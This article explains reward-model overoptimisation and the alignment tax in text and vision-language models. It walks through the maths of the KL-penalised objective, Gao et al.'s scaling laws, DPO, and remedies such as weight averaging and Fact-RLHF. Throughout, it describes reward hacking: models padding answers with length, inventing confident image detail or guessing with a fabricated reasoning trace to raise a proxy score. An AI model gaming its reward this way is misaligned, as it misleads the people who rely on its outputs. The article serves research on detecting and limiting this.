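# Reward-model overoptimisation and the alignment tax in multimodal models

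## Learned rewards and three ways training can cost ability

Reward-model overoptimisation occurs when developers train an AI model to raise a score that stands in for what people want (the proxy reward) and continue past the point where a higher score brings worse results. A related problem, the alignment tax, is the loss of ability on other tasks when developers train a model to behave as people want. Researchers first measured both in text-only models. In multimodal models, which read or produce images, the score can also rise while the output has less and less to do with the picture.

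The experiments concern two kinds of multimodal model. One is the vision-language model, which takes an image and text and answers in text. For example, it can give the total from a photograph of a receipt. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2025) describes three stages in building one. Developers first train the model on captioned images to align its internal representation of pictures with its representation of language. They then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good answers, and finally train it on human preferences. Most of the models surveyed in the paper had skipped the last stage. Practice has since changed, and *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) calls reinforcement learning against automatically checked answers a standard method for vision-language models.

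An image generator works in the other direction, from a text prompt to a picture. Many generators start from random noise and remove it over a series of steps. The reward scores the finished picture, for instance on how well it matches the prompt or how much people would like it.

### From comparisons to a score

Nobody has a formula for a good description of a photograph, so developers show a labeler two outputs for the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a reward model, a network that predicts these choices. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into a single number.

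The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, connects those numbers to the choices. For a prompt x and two outputs a and b:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(x, a) is the reward model's score for output a, and σ converts a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Fitting the network means making the labelers' choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all the pairs. This loss is 0.13 if the chosen output leads by two points and 2.13 if it trails by two, so the pairs that the network ranks in the wrong order affect its training most.

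Only differences enter the formula. Adding ten to every score changes nothing, and a reward of 7 has no meaning on its own.

The choices are also noisy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its text model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Labelers ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Any two labelers agreed about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on four-fifths of the labelers predicted 69.6% of the remaining labelers' choices, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they were trained on. The models were nearly as good at predicting a new labeler's choices as another labeler would be, but they were still wrong on about three pairs in ten.

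### Raising the score

With a reward in hand, developers train the model itself. The usual objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x))

in which

- x is a prompt from the training set, including the image if there is one, and y is an output that the model produces for it;
- r(x, y) is the proxy reward for that output;
- π is the model in training, and π(y | x) the probability that it produces y;
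- π₀ is the reference model, a fixed earlier copy, usually the model as it stood after SFT;
- E is the average over prompts and over outputs sampled from π;
- KL is the KL divergence, a measure of how far π's output probabilities have moved from π₀'s;
- β sets the price of moving.

The KL divergence is the sum, over all possible outputs, of π(y | x) · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)). Suppose a question has two possible answers and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. A trained model that gives them 90% and 10% has a divergence of 0.37. With β at 0.1, the penalty lowers the reward by 0.037 points.

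Ouyang and colleagues added this penalty to limit overoptimisation. It limits the effect of errors in the reward but does not correct them. The optimal solution to the objective gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). If the reward model scores one output two points too high and β is 1, that output's odds against any other are about 7.4 times what they should be. With β at 0.5, the factor is about 55. Phan and colleagues point out that the penalty also does not guarantee that the model keeps its abilities elsewhere, because developers compute it on prompts from the current task.

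The objective does not specify how to adjust the model. Ouyang and colleagues used the PPO algorithm, which trains an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect. Many of the newer experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which replaces that network with a comparison between outputs for the same prompt. The model produces a group of outputs for each prompt, and each output's score is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

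If four outputs have rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.28, so the group-relative scores are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first output more likely and the last one less likely, while the middle two contribute nothing to the update. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 would produce the same four scores. Lambert notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which the rewards hardly vary, and some versions of GRPO leave the division out. With a learned reward, a gap of 0.01 may be only noise, but the division would give it as much weight as the gap of 0.4 in the first example.

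### When the reward cannot check the image

A reward model that reads only the text gives "two dogs asleep on a red sofa" the same score whether the photograph shows two dogs, one dog or a cat. Confident detail may raise that score, and inventing detail is easier than getting it right. Adding the image to the reward model's input helps only as far as the model can interpret images, and it may misread small print or a crowded scene.

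Verifiable rewards, which come from checking an answer against a known solution, can be less safe than they look because the check usually covers only the final answer. If a question asks how many boats are in a harbour and offers four options, a model that ignores the photograph and guesses will be right a quarter of the time. When one guess in a group of four is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and GRPO gives the correct output +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. It applies the +1.73 to every word of the correct output, including any made-up account of counting the boats.

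*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), treats all of these as one problem. A reward compresses many qualities into one number, so outputs of very different worth can get the same score, and strong training pushes the model towards the ones that are easiest to produce. The survey calls the difference between the true objective and the proxy reward the proxy gap. The size of that difference means little, since a Bradley-Terry score has no fixed zero. The damage comes when the proxy reward ranks a worse output above a better one. For image generators, the survey gives high-contrast artefacts as an example of a surface trait that can earn reward.

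### Three costs

A lower benchmark score after training can have at least three explanations, and people often run them together.

In overoptimisation, the model gets worse at the intended task. The proxy reward rises while the gold reward falls. The gold reward is the better judgement, made by people or a stronger model in their place, that researchers use to check the proxy. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimised model can earn a high proxy reward even on new prompts, because the problem is in the proxy reward itself.

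Second, training can worsen qualities of the same output that the reward doesn't measure. A model trained to describe photographs more accurately might do so but also write descriptions three times as long, because the reward ignores length. Whether this counts as overoptimisation depends on how the developers define the task. Developers who wanted short descriptions all along would say that the model had got worse at the task itself.

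Forgetting affects abilities unrelated to the training task. A network uses many of the same weights to describe photographs and to do arithmetic, so changing them for one purpose can damage the other. This can happen even when the reward is correct. A model trained on perfectly marked geometry problems could still get worse at reading street signs. Phan and colleagues report losses of this general kind in vision-language models after reasoning training.

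The scores below are invented. They show how an imaginary vision-language model performs before and after its developers train it with a reward model to describe photographs.

| Measure (invented scores, 0 to 100) | Before | After | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward for the descriptions | 60 | 85 | None: training raises this score directly |
| Descriptions that people judge accurate after looking at the photograph | 70 | 62 | Overoptimisation |
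| Descriptions under 30 words | 90 | 55 | Quality that the reward omits |
| Correct answers to arithmetic problems without images | 58 | 51 | Forgetting |

A reward model that is better at checking descriptions against the photograph might restore accuracy, and a length penalty would shorten the long descriptions. Neither would restore the model's arithmetic, which would require the developers to include arithmetic in the training or limit how far the weights move. In a real experiment, the last column would be the hardest to fill in.

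### Where "alignment tax" comes from

The term "alignment tax" is older than most of these measurements and originally had a wider meaning. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces it to a talk that the researcher Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco on 29 August 2019. Christiano credited the notion to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He posted the talk on the forum LessWrong that October as *AI alignment landscape* (paulfchristiano, 2019), and another researcher, Rohin Shah, glossed the term there as "extra technical cost for safety". Yudkowsky had earlier described a similar cost in terms of time. The proposition in *aligning adds time* is that a careful project to build an aligned advanced AI would take at least 50% or two years longer than a reckless one, whichever is less. LessWrong's *alignment tax* entry describes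 extremes from "No Tax", where aligning a system loses no performance, to "Max Tax", where it loses all of it.

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) measured the alignment tax in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They placed 14 fictional conversations with a helpful assistant, 4,600 words in all, before a model's input and tested whether the model still did as well on language and coding tasks. Small models typically did worse, while large ones, up to 52 billion parameters, did about the same with or without the prompt. Forgetting did not cause the loss, because a prompt doesn't change a model's weights. The researchers presume that the prompt confused the small models.

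Ouyang and colleagues then used the term "alignment tax" for the drop in GPT-3's abilities during RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Scores fell on the reading tests SQuAD and DROP, on HellaSwag, which tests choosing a sensible continuation, and on French-to-English translation. The researchers greatly reduced these losses by mixing in updates on the kind of text GPT-3 had first trained on. The reward model stayed the same and labelers liked the outputs just as much, so most of the tax looks like forgetting.

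The alignment tax is now often calculated by simple subtraction. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) takes a base model's accuracy and subtracts that of the version its developers trained further. Averaged over 101 languages, the raw tax is 9.5 percentage points for the largest Gemma 4 model and 1.0 for the largest Qwen 3.5. Raw points can mislead because guessing scores 50% on this test, and in the languages with the least training data the base models were already close to that, so they had little accuracy to lose. For TinyAya, a small model, the tax is 4.4 points in the best-resourced languages and only 0.3 in the worst-resourced. The paper's main analysis therefore divides the loss by the base model's margin above chance. Even with this correction, the measure combines the effects of everything the developers did after the base model,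 so it cannot show which step caused the loss.

### Attributing a loss to the reward

If the invented table were a real result, both columns would have to come from the same starting model. A comparison between two companies' released models mixes the effect of the reward with the effects of differences in size, data and much else.

Next, the researchers would compare this result with SFT by training a second copy of the starting model, for a similar time, to imitate good descriptions of the same photographs. If its arithmetic score also dropped, from 58 to 52, then learning to describe photographs by either method would account for six of the seven lost points, and the reward would have little to do with them. If the score stayed at 58, reinforcement learning would be the more likely cause. This comparison changes both the algorithm and the reward, so separating their effects would require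 another reinforcement learning run with the same algorithm and a better reward.

Held-out metrics, which play no part in training, test whether the gain in reward is real. In the table, one such metric comes from people looking at the photographs. Lambert describes a cheaper method: split the preference data in half, fit a reward model to each half, train against one and track the score from the other. This catches the quirks of a single network, but it is much less able to detect a bias that the labelers share, such as a preference for long answers, because both halves of the data contain it. Ouyang and colleagues brought in new labelers who had produced none of the training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers did. This is better evidence that the gain is real, although the new labelers came from the same vendors.

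The researchers would also need to measure accuracy at several points during training. If it fell from 70 to 62, it could have declined steadily, in which case the reward was a poor guide from the start. It could also have risen to 76 before it fell, and stopping early would have kept the gain. Only the second pattern has the turning point that defines overoptimisation. Researchers often plot such measurements against KL divergence instead of training steps so they can compare runs that moved away from the reference model at different speeds.

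## What was measured first in text-only models

Finding the turning point that defines overoptimisation requires rating outputs from many stages of training for every reward model under test, and people are too slow and expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human raters with a reward model.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" treats the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. The researchers used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, marking the higher-scoring output in each pair as preferred. They set aside 10,000 pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they raised the proxy reward of a GPT-3 model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning and recorded its gold score along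 the way. A gold score takes little computing time, so they could take far more measurements than human labelers could have supplied.

They used reinforcement learning with PPO for some runs, mostly without the KL penalty, and best-of-n sampling for others. Best-of-n sampling does not change the model's weights. The model produces n outputs for a prompt, and the one with the highest proxy reward becomes the answer. This selection changes the probability of each answer, as training does, and the resulting KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. It is 1.4 for the best of 10, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10.0 for the best of 60,000.

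### A rise and a fall

With both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. Gao and colleagues described the gold reward with two formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)
- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

*R* is the gold reward gained since optimisation began, measured in standard deviations of the gold score. The constants *a* and *b* differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, *a* determines how fast the gold reward rises at first, and *b* determines how fast errors in the proxy reduce the gain.

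The researchers tried several formulas and kept the ones that fitted. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where it has an infinite slope. The best-of-n formula passed a harder test, because the researchers chose it after seeing results for n up to 1,000 and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

Each formula gives the point at which to stop. For reinforcement learning, the slope of R is a − b log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. The peak is therefore at d* = exp(a/b − 1). At that distance a − b log d* equals b, so the height of the peak is b d*. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, which puts the peak at d* = a/(2b) and makes its height a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

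Suppose a reinforcement learning run has a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, which are invented values. Then d* = exp(1.5) = 4.48, a KL divergence of about 20, and the gold reward there is 0.2 × 4.48 = 0.90. The gold reward falls to 0.67 at a divergence of 64 and to zero at 148, where the model is no better than before training, although its proxy reward may be the highest of the run. Stopping too early loses much less reward. At a divergence of 10, half the optimal value, the model already has 95% of the peak gold reward.

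With a better proxy, the gold score peaks higher and at a larger KL divergence. In the reinforcement learning runs, larger proxies had a smaller b, while a stayed about the same. If b in the example falls from 0.2 to 0.15, the peak moves from a KL divergence of 20 to 106, and its height rises from 0.90 to 1.55. Training on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices. Going through the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not change the gold score, whereas using 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

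Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes of the model being trained, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. A model can change its wording in ways that increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward. KL divergence is therefore a poor scale for comparing different algorithms, though it is fair for comparing runs of the same one.

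### Why random error is not enough

The simplest account of overoptimisation is that the proxy is noisy, so selecting for a high proxy reward partly selects for lucky errors. Gao and colleagues worked out what this would predict. Let the proxy reward be X + Z, where X is the gold reward and Z an independent error, both with a mean of zero. If both have Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, the expected gold reward of an output with proxy reward c is

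c · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the error varies as much as the gold reward does, an output with a proxy reward of 2 has an expected gold reward of 1, and an output with a proxy reward of 4 has an expected gold reward of 2. The expected gold reward rises by half as much as the proxy reward. Noise of this kind slows improvement but never causes a decline, however far the optimisation goes.

The measured curves do decline, so something else must be happening. The noise could have a different distribution, with rare but enormous errors. The researchers think it more likely that the proxy becomes less accurate as outputs move away from its training data. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training comparisons, the proxy may learn that longer is always better. Hard optimisation would then produce answers longer than any in the training data, where extra length no longer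 helps. The researchers had seen models write overlong answers in other experiments, but they didn't run a test to separate this cause from others.

In one of their examples, the gold reward for a single prompt fell and then recovered as the number of sampled answers grew. The prompt was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy reward was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, with rewards of 0.95 and 0.55. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

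Gao and colleagues trained with KL penalties of several strengths and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. A penalty made the model settle at a shorter distance, as stopping early would have done. At any given distance, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, which widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

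Collecting new comparisons during training is, in theory, a more promising remedy. If developers divide a run into k equal stages and fit a new reward model before each, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gold reward of b d log k. In the earlier example, four stages would add 1.24 to the peak of 0.90. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when the stages become very short.

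The experiment depends on a gold model that only approximates human judgement. If labelers consistently overrated confident answers, the gold model would too, and the resulting damage would appear as improvement on the gold curve. The gold and proxy models also come from the same GPT-3 family and may share mistakes. The decline could start sooner than these curves indicate if real people judged the answers.

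### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K, meaning the largest divergence that developers allow, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

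The limit depends on the smaller of two quantities, the number of comparisons and the budget for how far the model may move. Increasing only the larger one does not help.

The proof treats training as choosing from a large list of possible responses. The gold reward of each response is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation s. For a given prompt, each response is suitable with probability p. The starting model chooses among suitable responses without any information about their rewards, while the trained model can use M pairwise comparisons.

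The KL budget K sets one limit on how far optimisation can raise the average reward. For Gaussian rewards with standard deviation s, a standard inequality bounds the gain by K/t + ts²/2 for every positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/s, where it equals s√(2K).

The amount of comparison data sets another ceiling on the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. Even with perfect knowledge of every response in the comparisons, the model could do no better than pick the best of the suitable ones, of which there are about 2pM. The highest of N Gaussian draws grows only as √(2 log N), because extreme values are rare. The ceiling is therefore s√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

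Aouad and colleagues show that these ceilings are not far too high by describing a procedure that comes close to them. It compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, which uses all M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. It then chooses the best suitable response that the KL budget allows. The square root only halves the logarithm, so for large budgets and datasets the procedure comes within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling. If the labels are noisy, ranking responses by the share of comparisons they win works nearly as well, given enough comparisons.

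Ignoring the constants and assuming that the KL budget is large enough, the formula gives these returns:

| Comparisons (M) | log M | √log M | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 2.63 | |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 3.03 | 15% |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 3.39 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 3.72 | 10% |

Doubling the figure for 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. But with a KL budget of 5, all four rows would give the same result, because log M is already above 5 in the first row. The practical advice is therefore to let the KL budget grow in step with log M.

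Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then measured the highest gold reward each could achieve when choosing from 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. With exact labels, a curve of the form constant + slope × √log M fitted this peak with an R² of 0.970 to 0.992. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the exact ones, R² fell to between 0.95 and 0.96.

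The evidence against faster growth is strong. For the smallest proxy with exact labels, a straight line in M explained 57% of the variation and a curve in √M explained 80%. The evidence for the exact formula is weaker, because log M explained 99.0%, compared with 99.2% for √log M, and log M fit very slightly better with noisy labels. Each fit is also based on only ten trained proxies. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the results don't separate the benefit of more comparisons from the benefit of more varied ones.

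The researchers either took the best of n responses or reweighted the sampled responses to imitate the ideal result of training. The experiment involved no human labelling or reinforcement learning. The theorem also describes the best case, in which KL divergence beyond log M brings no benefit but does no harm. With a real proxy it can do harm, as the falling curves of 2022 show.

### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

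Many developers skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), rearranges the formula for the optimal solution to the KL-penalised objective to give an output's reward in terms of its probability, as β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference in reward between two outputs for the same prompt, so developers can fit the model itself to the labelers' choices.

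The model then serves as its own reward model, and β still controls how far it moves from the reference model.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether the rise and fall still occurs without a separate proxy reward model. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, which differ in their loss functions, and trained with seven values of β for each. In place of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to the ones in the dataset.

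For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Models with a loose KL constraint often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data. The reinforcement learning formula from 2022 fitted the win rates with about half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted them about as well as the 2022 formula, so these results don't show which formula is right.

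The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to decline and showed little or none with IPO. This seems to contradict the 2022 result, in which the size of the model being trained hardly mattered. A likely explanation is that a model trained with DPO also serves as the proxy reward model, and larger proxies did better in 2022 too.

For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's win rate and either its training loss or how accurately its implied rewards predicted the labelers' choices. A length penalty, aimed at one known way of exploiting preference data, changed the shape of the curve but did not remove the fall in win rate. Developers who want to stop training when win rate peaks therefore need a person or a stronger model to judge the outputs during training.

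### Mixing the old data back in

To reduce InstructGPT's alignment tax, Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the training objective:

γ · E[log π(x)], averaged over passages x from GPT-3's original training text

The pretraining term is larger when the model gives ordinary text a high probability, which is what GPT-3 was first trained to do. The coefficient γ sets the term's weight relative to the reward. The researchers set γ to 27.8 and used eight passages of pretraining text for every output they scored.

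They chose γ by experiment. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, any γ of at least 20 reversed the losses on SQuAD and DROP, the two reading tests they used for tuning. The final models scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still lower on SQuAD, DROP and translation.

A stronger KL penalty could not replace the pretraining data. The researchers raised the penalty's coefficient, β, a hundredfold, from 0.02 to 2.0, measuring divergence from the original GPT-3. Scores on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. The researchers computed the penalty only on the training prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers. They concluded that the pretraining data themselves were critical.

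Mixing in old data also reduced the gain in truthfulness from RLHF, an effect that the overall preference ratings don't show. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions. With a standard question-and-answer prompt and automatic grading, the smallest GPT-3 gave true and informative answers 19% of the time. RLHF without old data raised this to 52%, but RLHF with old data raised it only to 29%. For the largest model, the corresponding figures were 25%, 75% and 69%. Mixing therefore removed most of the small model's gain and about an eighth of the large model's.

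Ouyang and colleagues measured the tax against GPT-3 as it was before any fine-tuning, so some of it may come from SFT.

### Averaging the weights

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) used the model after SFT as their baseline, which isolates the effect of RLHF. They started with OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters and public training data. After SFT, they trained it on preferences for helpful and harmless answers. In the main experiments, they sampled 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, kept the highest-reward answer to each, fine-tuned the model on those answers and repeated the process ten times.

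As the reward increased, scores for reading comprehension and French-to-English translation fell steadily. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell, so a single measurement could have made RLHF appear to improve or damage common sense, depending on when in training it was taken.

The remedy that worked best was almost crude. If w₀ stands for the weights before RLHF and w₁ for the weights after it, the averaged model has the weights

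(1 − λ) w₀ + λ w₁, with λ between 0 and 1

Every weight in the network moves part of the way back to its old value. This requires no further training, and developers can try many values of λ on a finished model.

Moving halfway back from w₁ to w₀ can recover more than half of the lost ability while giving up less than half of the gain in reward. Suppose, as a simplification, that the loss of old abilities grows with the square of the distance from w₀, and that the shortfall in reward grows with the square of the distance from w₁. The midpoint then has only a quarter of the forgetting and keeps three-quarters of the gain in reward. Real networks are not this regular, and the advantage disappears if either score drops suddenly between the two models.

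Lin and colleagues give a different explanation, based on a simple classifier that relies on many weak clues, each of which sometimes fails. Two versions of the classifier may learn partly different clues. If their tasks are similar, the averaged version can use both sets of clues, which are less likely to all fail together. Averaging doesn't help when both versions use exactly the same clues, or when the tasks have nothing in common, because the clues for one task don't help with the other.

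They therefore expected averaging to help most in the layers near the input, where a language model handles basic features of words that every task needs. They divided the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging the block nearest the input improved both the reward and the scores on the other tasks, at least for some values of λ. The result fits the explanation, although a classifier with a single layer of features is much simpler than a language model.

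The researchers compared averaging with a long list of alternatives:

- stopping early;
- penalising changes to the weights, or to the model's predictions;
- training only a small set of added weights (the LoRA method);
- a KL penalty at three strengths;
- replaying old training data, much as InstructGPT's developers did.

Averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and old abilities than nearly all the other methods. The exception was replay, which did better on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. The largest replay run used about 1.6 billion tokens (words and word fragments), little more than a thousandth of the 1.2 trillion in the original training data, and may have included hardly any examples of many abilities. Outsiders also cannot use replay when a model's training data are secret, as they usually are.

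A refined version of the method gives each of the three blocks its own λ. The developers fix the average of the three values and choose the combination that best preserves the reward, using about 2,000 high-reward answers and no data from the tasks they want to protect. Dividing the network into six or nine blocks worked slightly less well, probably because tuning more values raised the reward but lowered reading comprehension.

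Lin and colleagues applied this version to two public 7-billion-parameter models trained with DPO. The win rate in the table is the share of the models' answers that GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred to its own.

| Model | Win rate | Reading comprehension | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| The same, averaged | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
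| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| The same, averaged | 11.5% | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every score improved, with reading up by more than a point. The changes in common sense are too small to mean much without error margins. The table also omits the models' scores before DPO, so readers can't tell how much of the alignment tax the averaging recovered.

For these models the researchers used a λ of 0.2, which they recommend as a general setting. By their formula, the post-RLHF model then contributes only a fifth of the weights, and it is surprising that this would not reduce alignment. Anyone copying the method would benefit from testing several values. All of these experiments used text-only models, and a vision-language model has further abilities, such as reading small text, that a suitable λ would have to preserve.

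The rise-and-fall curves measure performance on the rewarded task, and the tax studies measure performance on other tasks. A developer who stopped training exactly at the peak of the gold reward could still have a model that had become worse at French. The main experiments on weight averaging have the reverse problem, because Lin and colleagues used their own reward model to measure alignment. Averaging lowered the reward, but some of the lost reward may have come from overoptimisation and made no difference to human judges. Finding out how much would require measuring a gold reward on the same models.

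## The first vision-language model trained on human preferences

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply RLHF to a vision-language model, in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*. They wanted to stop the model from hallucinating, or describing things that are not in the picture, and they measured the effect of RLHF on general ability as well as on this task.

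The researchers started from LLaVA, an open model that joins an image encoder to the language model Vicuna. LLaVA's developers had fine-tuned it on about 150,000 conversations that GPT-4 wrote from captions and lists of object positions, without seeing the images. Some conversations mentioned things that were not in the picture, and LLaVA learned to do the same. Imitation can cause hallucination even when the training answers are right. If an answer names a detail too small for the model to make out, the model learns to guess.

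Before any reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues expanded the fine-tuning data with 83,000 yes-or-no questions, 16,000 multiple-choice questions and 23,000 captions, all drawn from human-made datasets. With this data, the 7-billion-parameter (7B) version scored 52.1% on MMBench, a multiple-choice test of 20 visual abilities, compared with 38.7% for the original LLaVA.

### A reward model with the same weak eyesight

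Sun and colleagues then showed crowdworkers pairs of the improved model's answers to questions about images. The workers chose the answer with fewer hallucinations and considered helpfulness only if the two were equal in this respect. The 10,000 comparisons cost about $3,000. The researchers fitted a reward model to these comparisons, starting from a fine-tuned model of the same kind, and then ran PPO for about 500 steps with a KL penalty (β = 0.1).

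A reward model that starts from a fine-tuned model can already relate images to text, so it needs much less training data, but it also inherits that model's mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, LLaVA described the yellow cap of a fire hydrant in a photograph as red. A reward model that makes the same mistake will score "red" above "yellow", and training on its scores will make the error more likely. If the reward model can't detect the cap at all, it can only score the answers by their wording.

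These errors do more harm than independent noise would, because the reward model tends to be wrong about the same details as the model in training.

### What the reward cost

The table shows the results for the 7B model, with one training run per row.

| Training | MMBench | POPE | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 52.1 | 82.7 | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| RLHF, 7B reward model | 50.8 | 82.7 | 87.8 | 1.8 |
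| RLHF, 13B reward model | 48.9 | 82.7 | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| RLHF, 13B reward model, with the remedy | 51.4 | 81.5 | 94.1 | 2.1 |

POPE consists of questions about whether a particular object is in the picture. LLaVA-Bench tests open-ended conversation. GPT-4 judges the answers, and a score of 100 means they are as good as those of text-only GPT-4. MMHal-Bench has 96 questions that the researchers designed to make the original LLaVA hallucinate. GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 to 6 by comparing it with a human-written one.

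Plain RLHF did reduce the 7B model's general ability somewhat. With the larger reward model, its conversation score rose by 7.1 points and its MMBench score fell by 3.2. Both changes were smaller with the smaller reward model. In the text-only experiments, a larger proxy reward model allowed a higher peak on the rewarded task, but that does not protect performance on other tasks.

The loss may have occurred because RLHF on conversations made the model forget some of what it had just learned about answering multiple-choice questions. Sun and colleagues also ran RLHF on the original LLaVA, without the extra fine-tuning data, and all four scores rose, with MMBench going from 38.7 to 40.0. The loss appeared only in the model that had been fine-tuned on the extra data.

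The hallucination score did not change, although the crowdworkers had judged answers on hallucination first. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the model raising its reward by writing longer answers, which gave it more opportunities to hallucinate. They also note that automated judges may favour long answers, so length could explain part of the gain on LLaVA-Bench too.

The paper reports no repeated runs or error bars, but a rough calculation can suggest which of these differences are larger than chance would produce. If one question in ten changes from right to wrong, or back, between two versions of a model, the difference between their scores on a 1,000-question test has a standard error of 1 point. By that standard, a drop of 0.7 points could easily be chance, a drop of 1.3 is weak evidence, and a drop of 3.2 is probably real for these two models. The calculation doesn't show whether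 a second training run would reproduce that drop.

### Showing the captions to the reward model

The remedy gives the reward model text to check the answer against. For most images, this text was five human-written captions. If all five mention one dog, the reward model can reject an answer about two dogs without having to count them in the image. The model being trained isn't given the captions, so it doesn't need them after training. The method can only catch errors that conflict with the captions, so an invented pattern on the dog's collar would probably pass.

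The researchers also added two scoring rules. The first gives 2 points for a correct answer to a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question. The second adjusts the score for length by dividing the number of tokens in the answer by 896 and multiplying the result by a coefficient that depends on the type of question. A 200-token answer loses 2.2 points on a general question and 8.9 on one that asks for a detailed description, but gains 0.6 on a complex reasoning question.

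With all of these changes, the MMBench score returned to 51.4 and the conversation score stayed high. The researchers introduced the captions and the rules together, so their separate effects can't be determined from the table. MMBench is a multiple-choice test, so the reward for correct multiple-choice answers may have raised the score more than the captions did.

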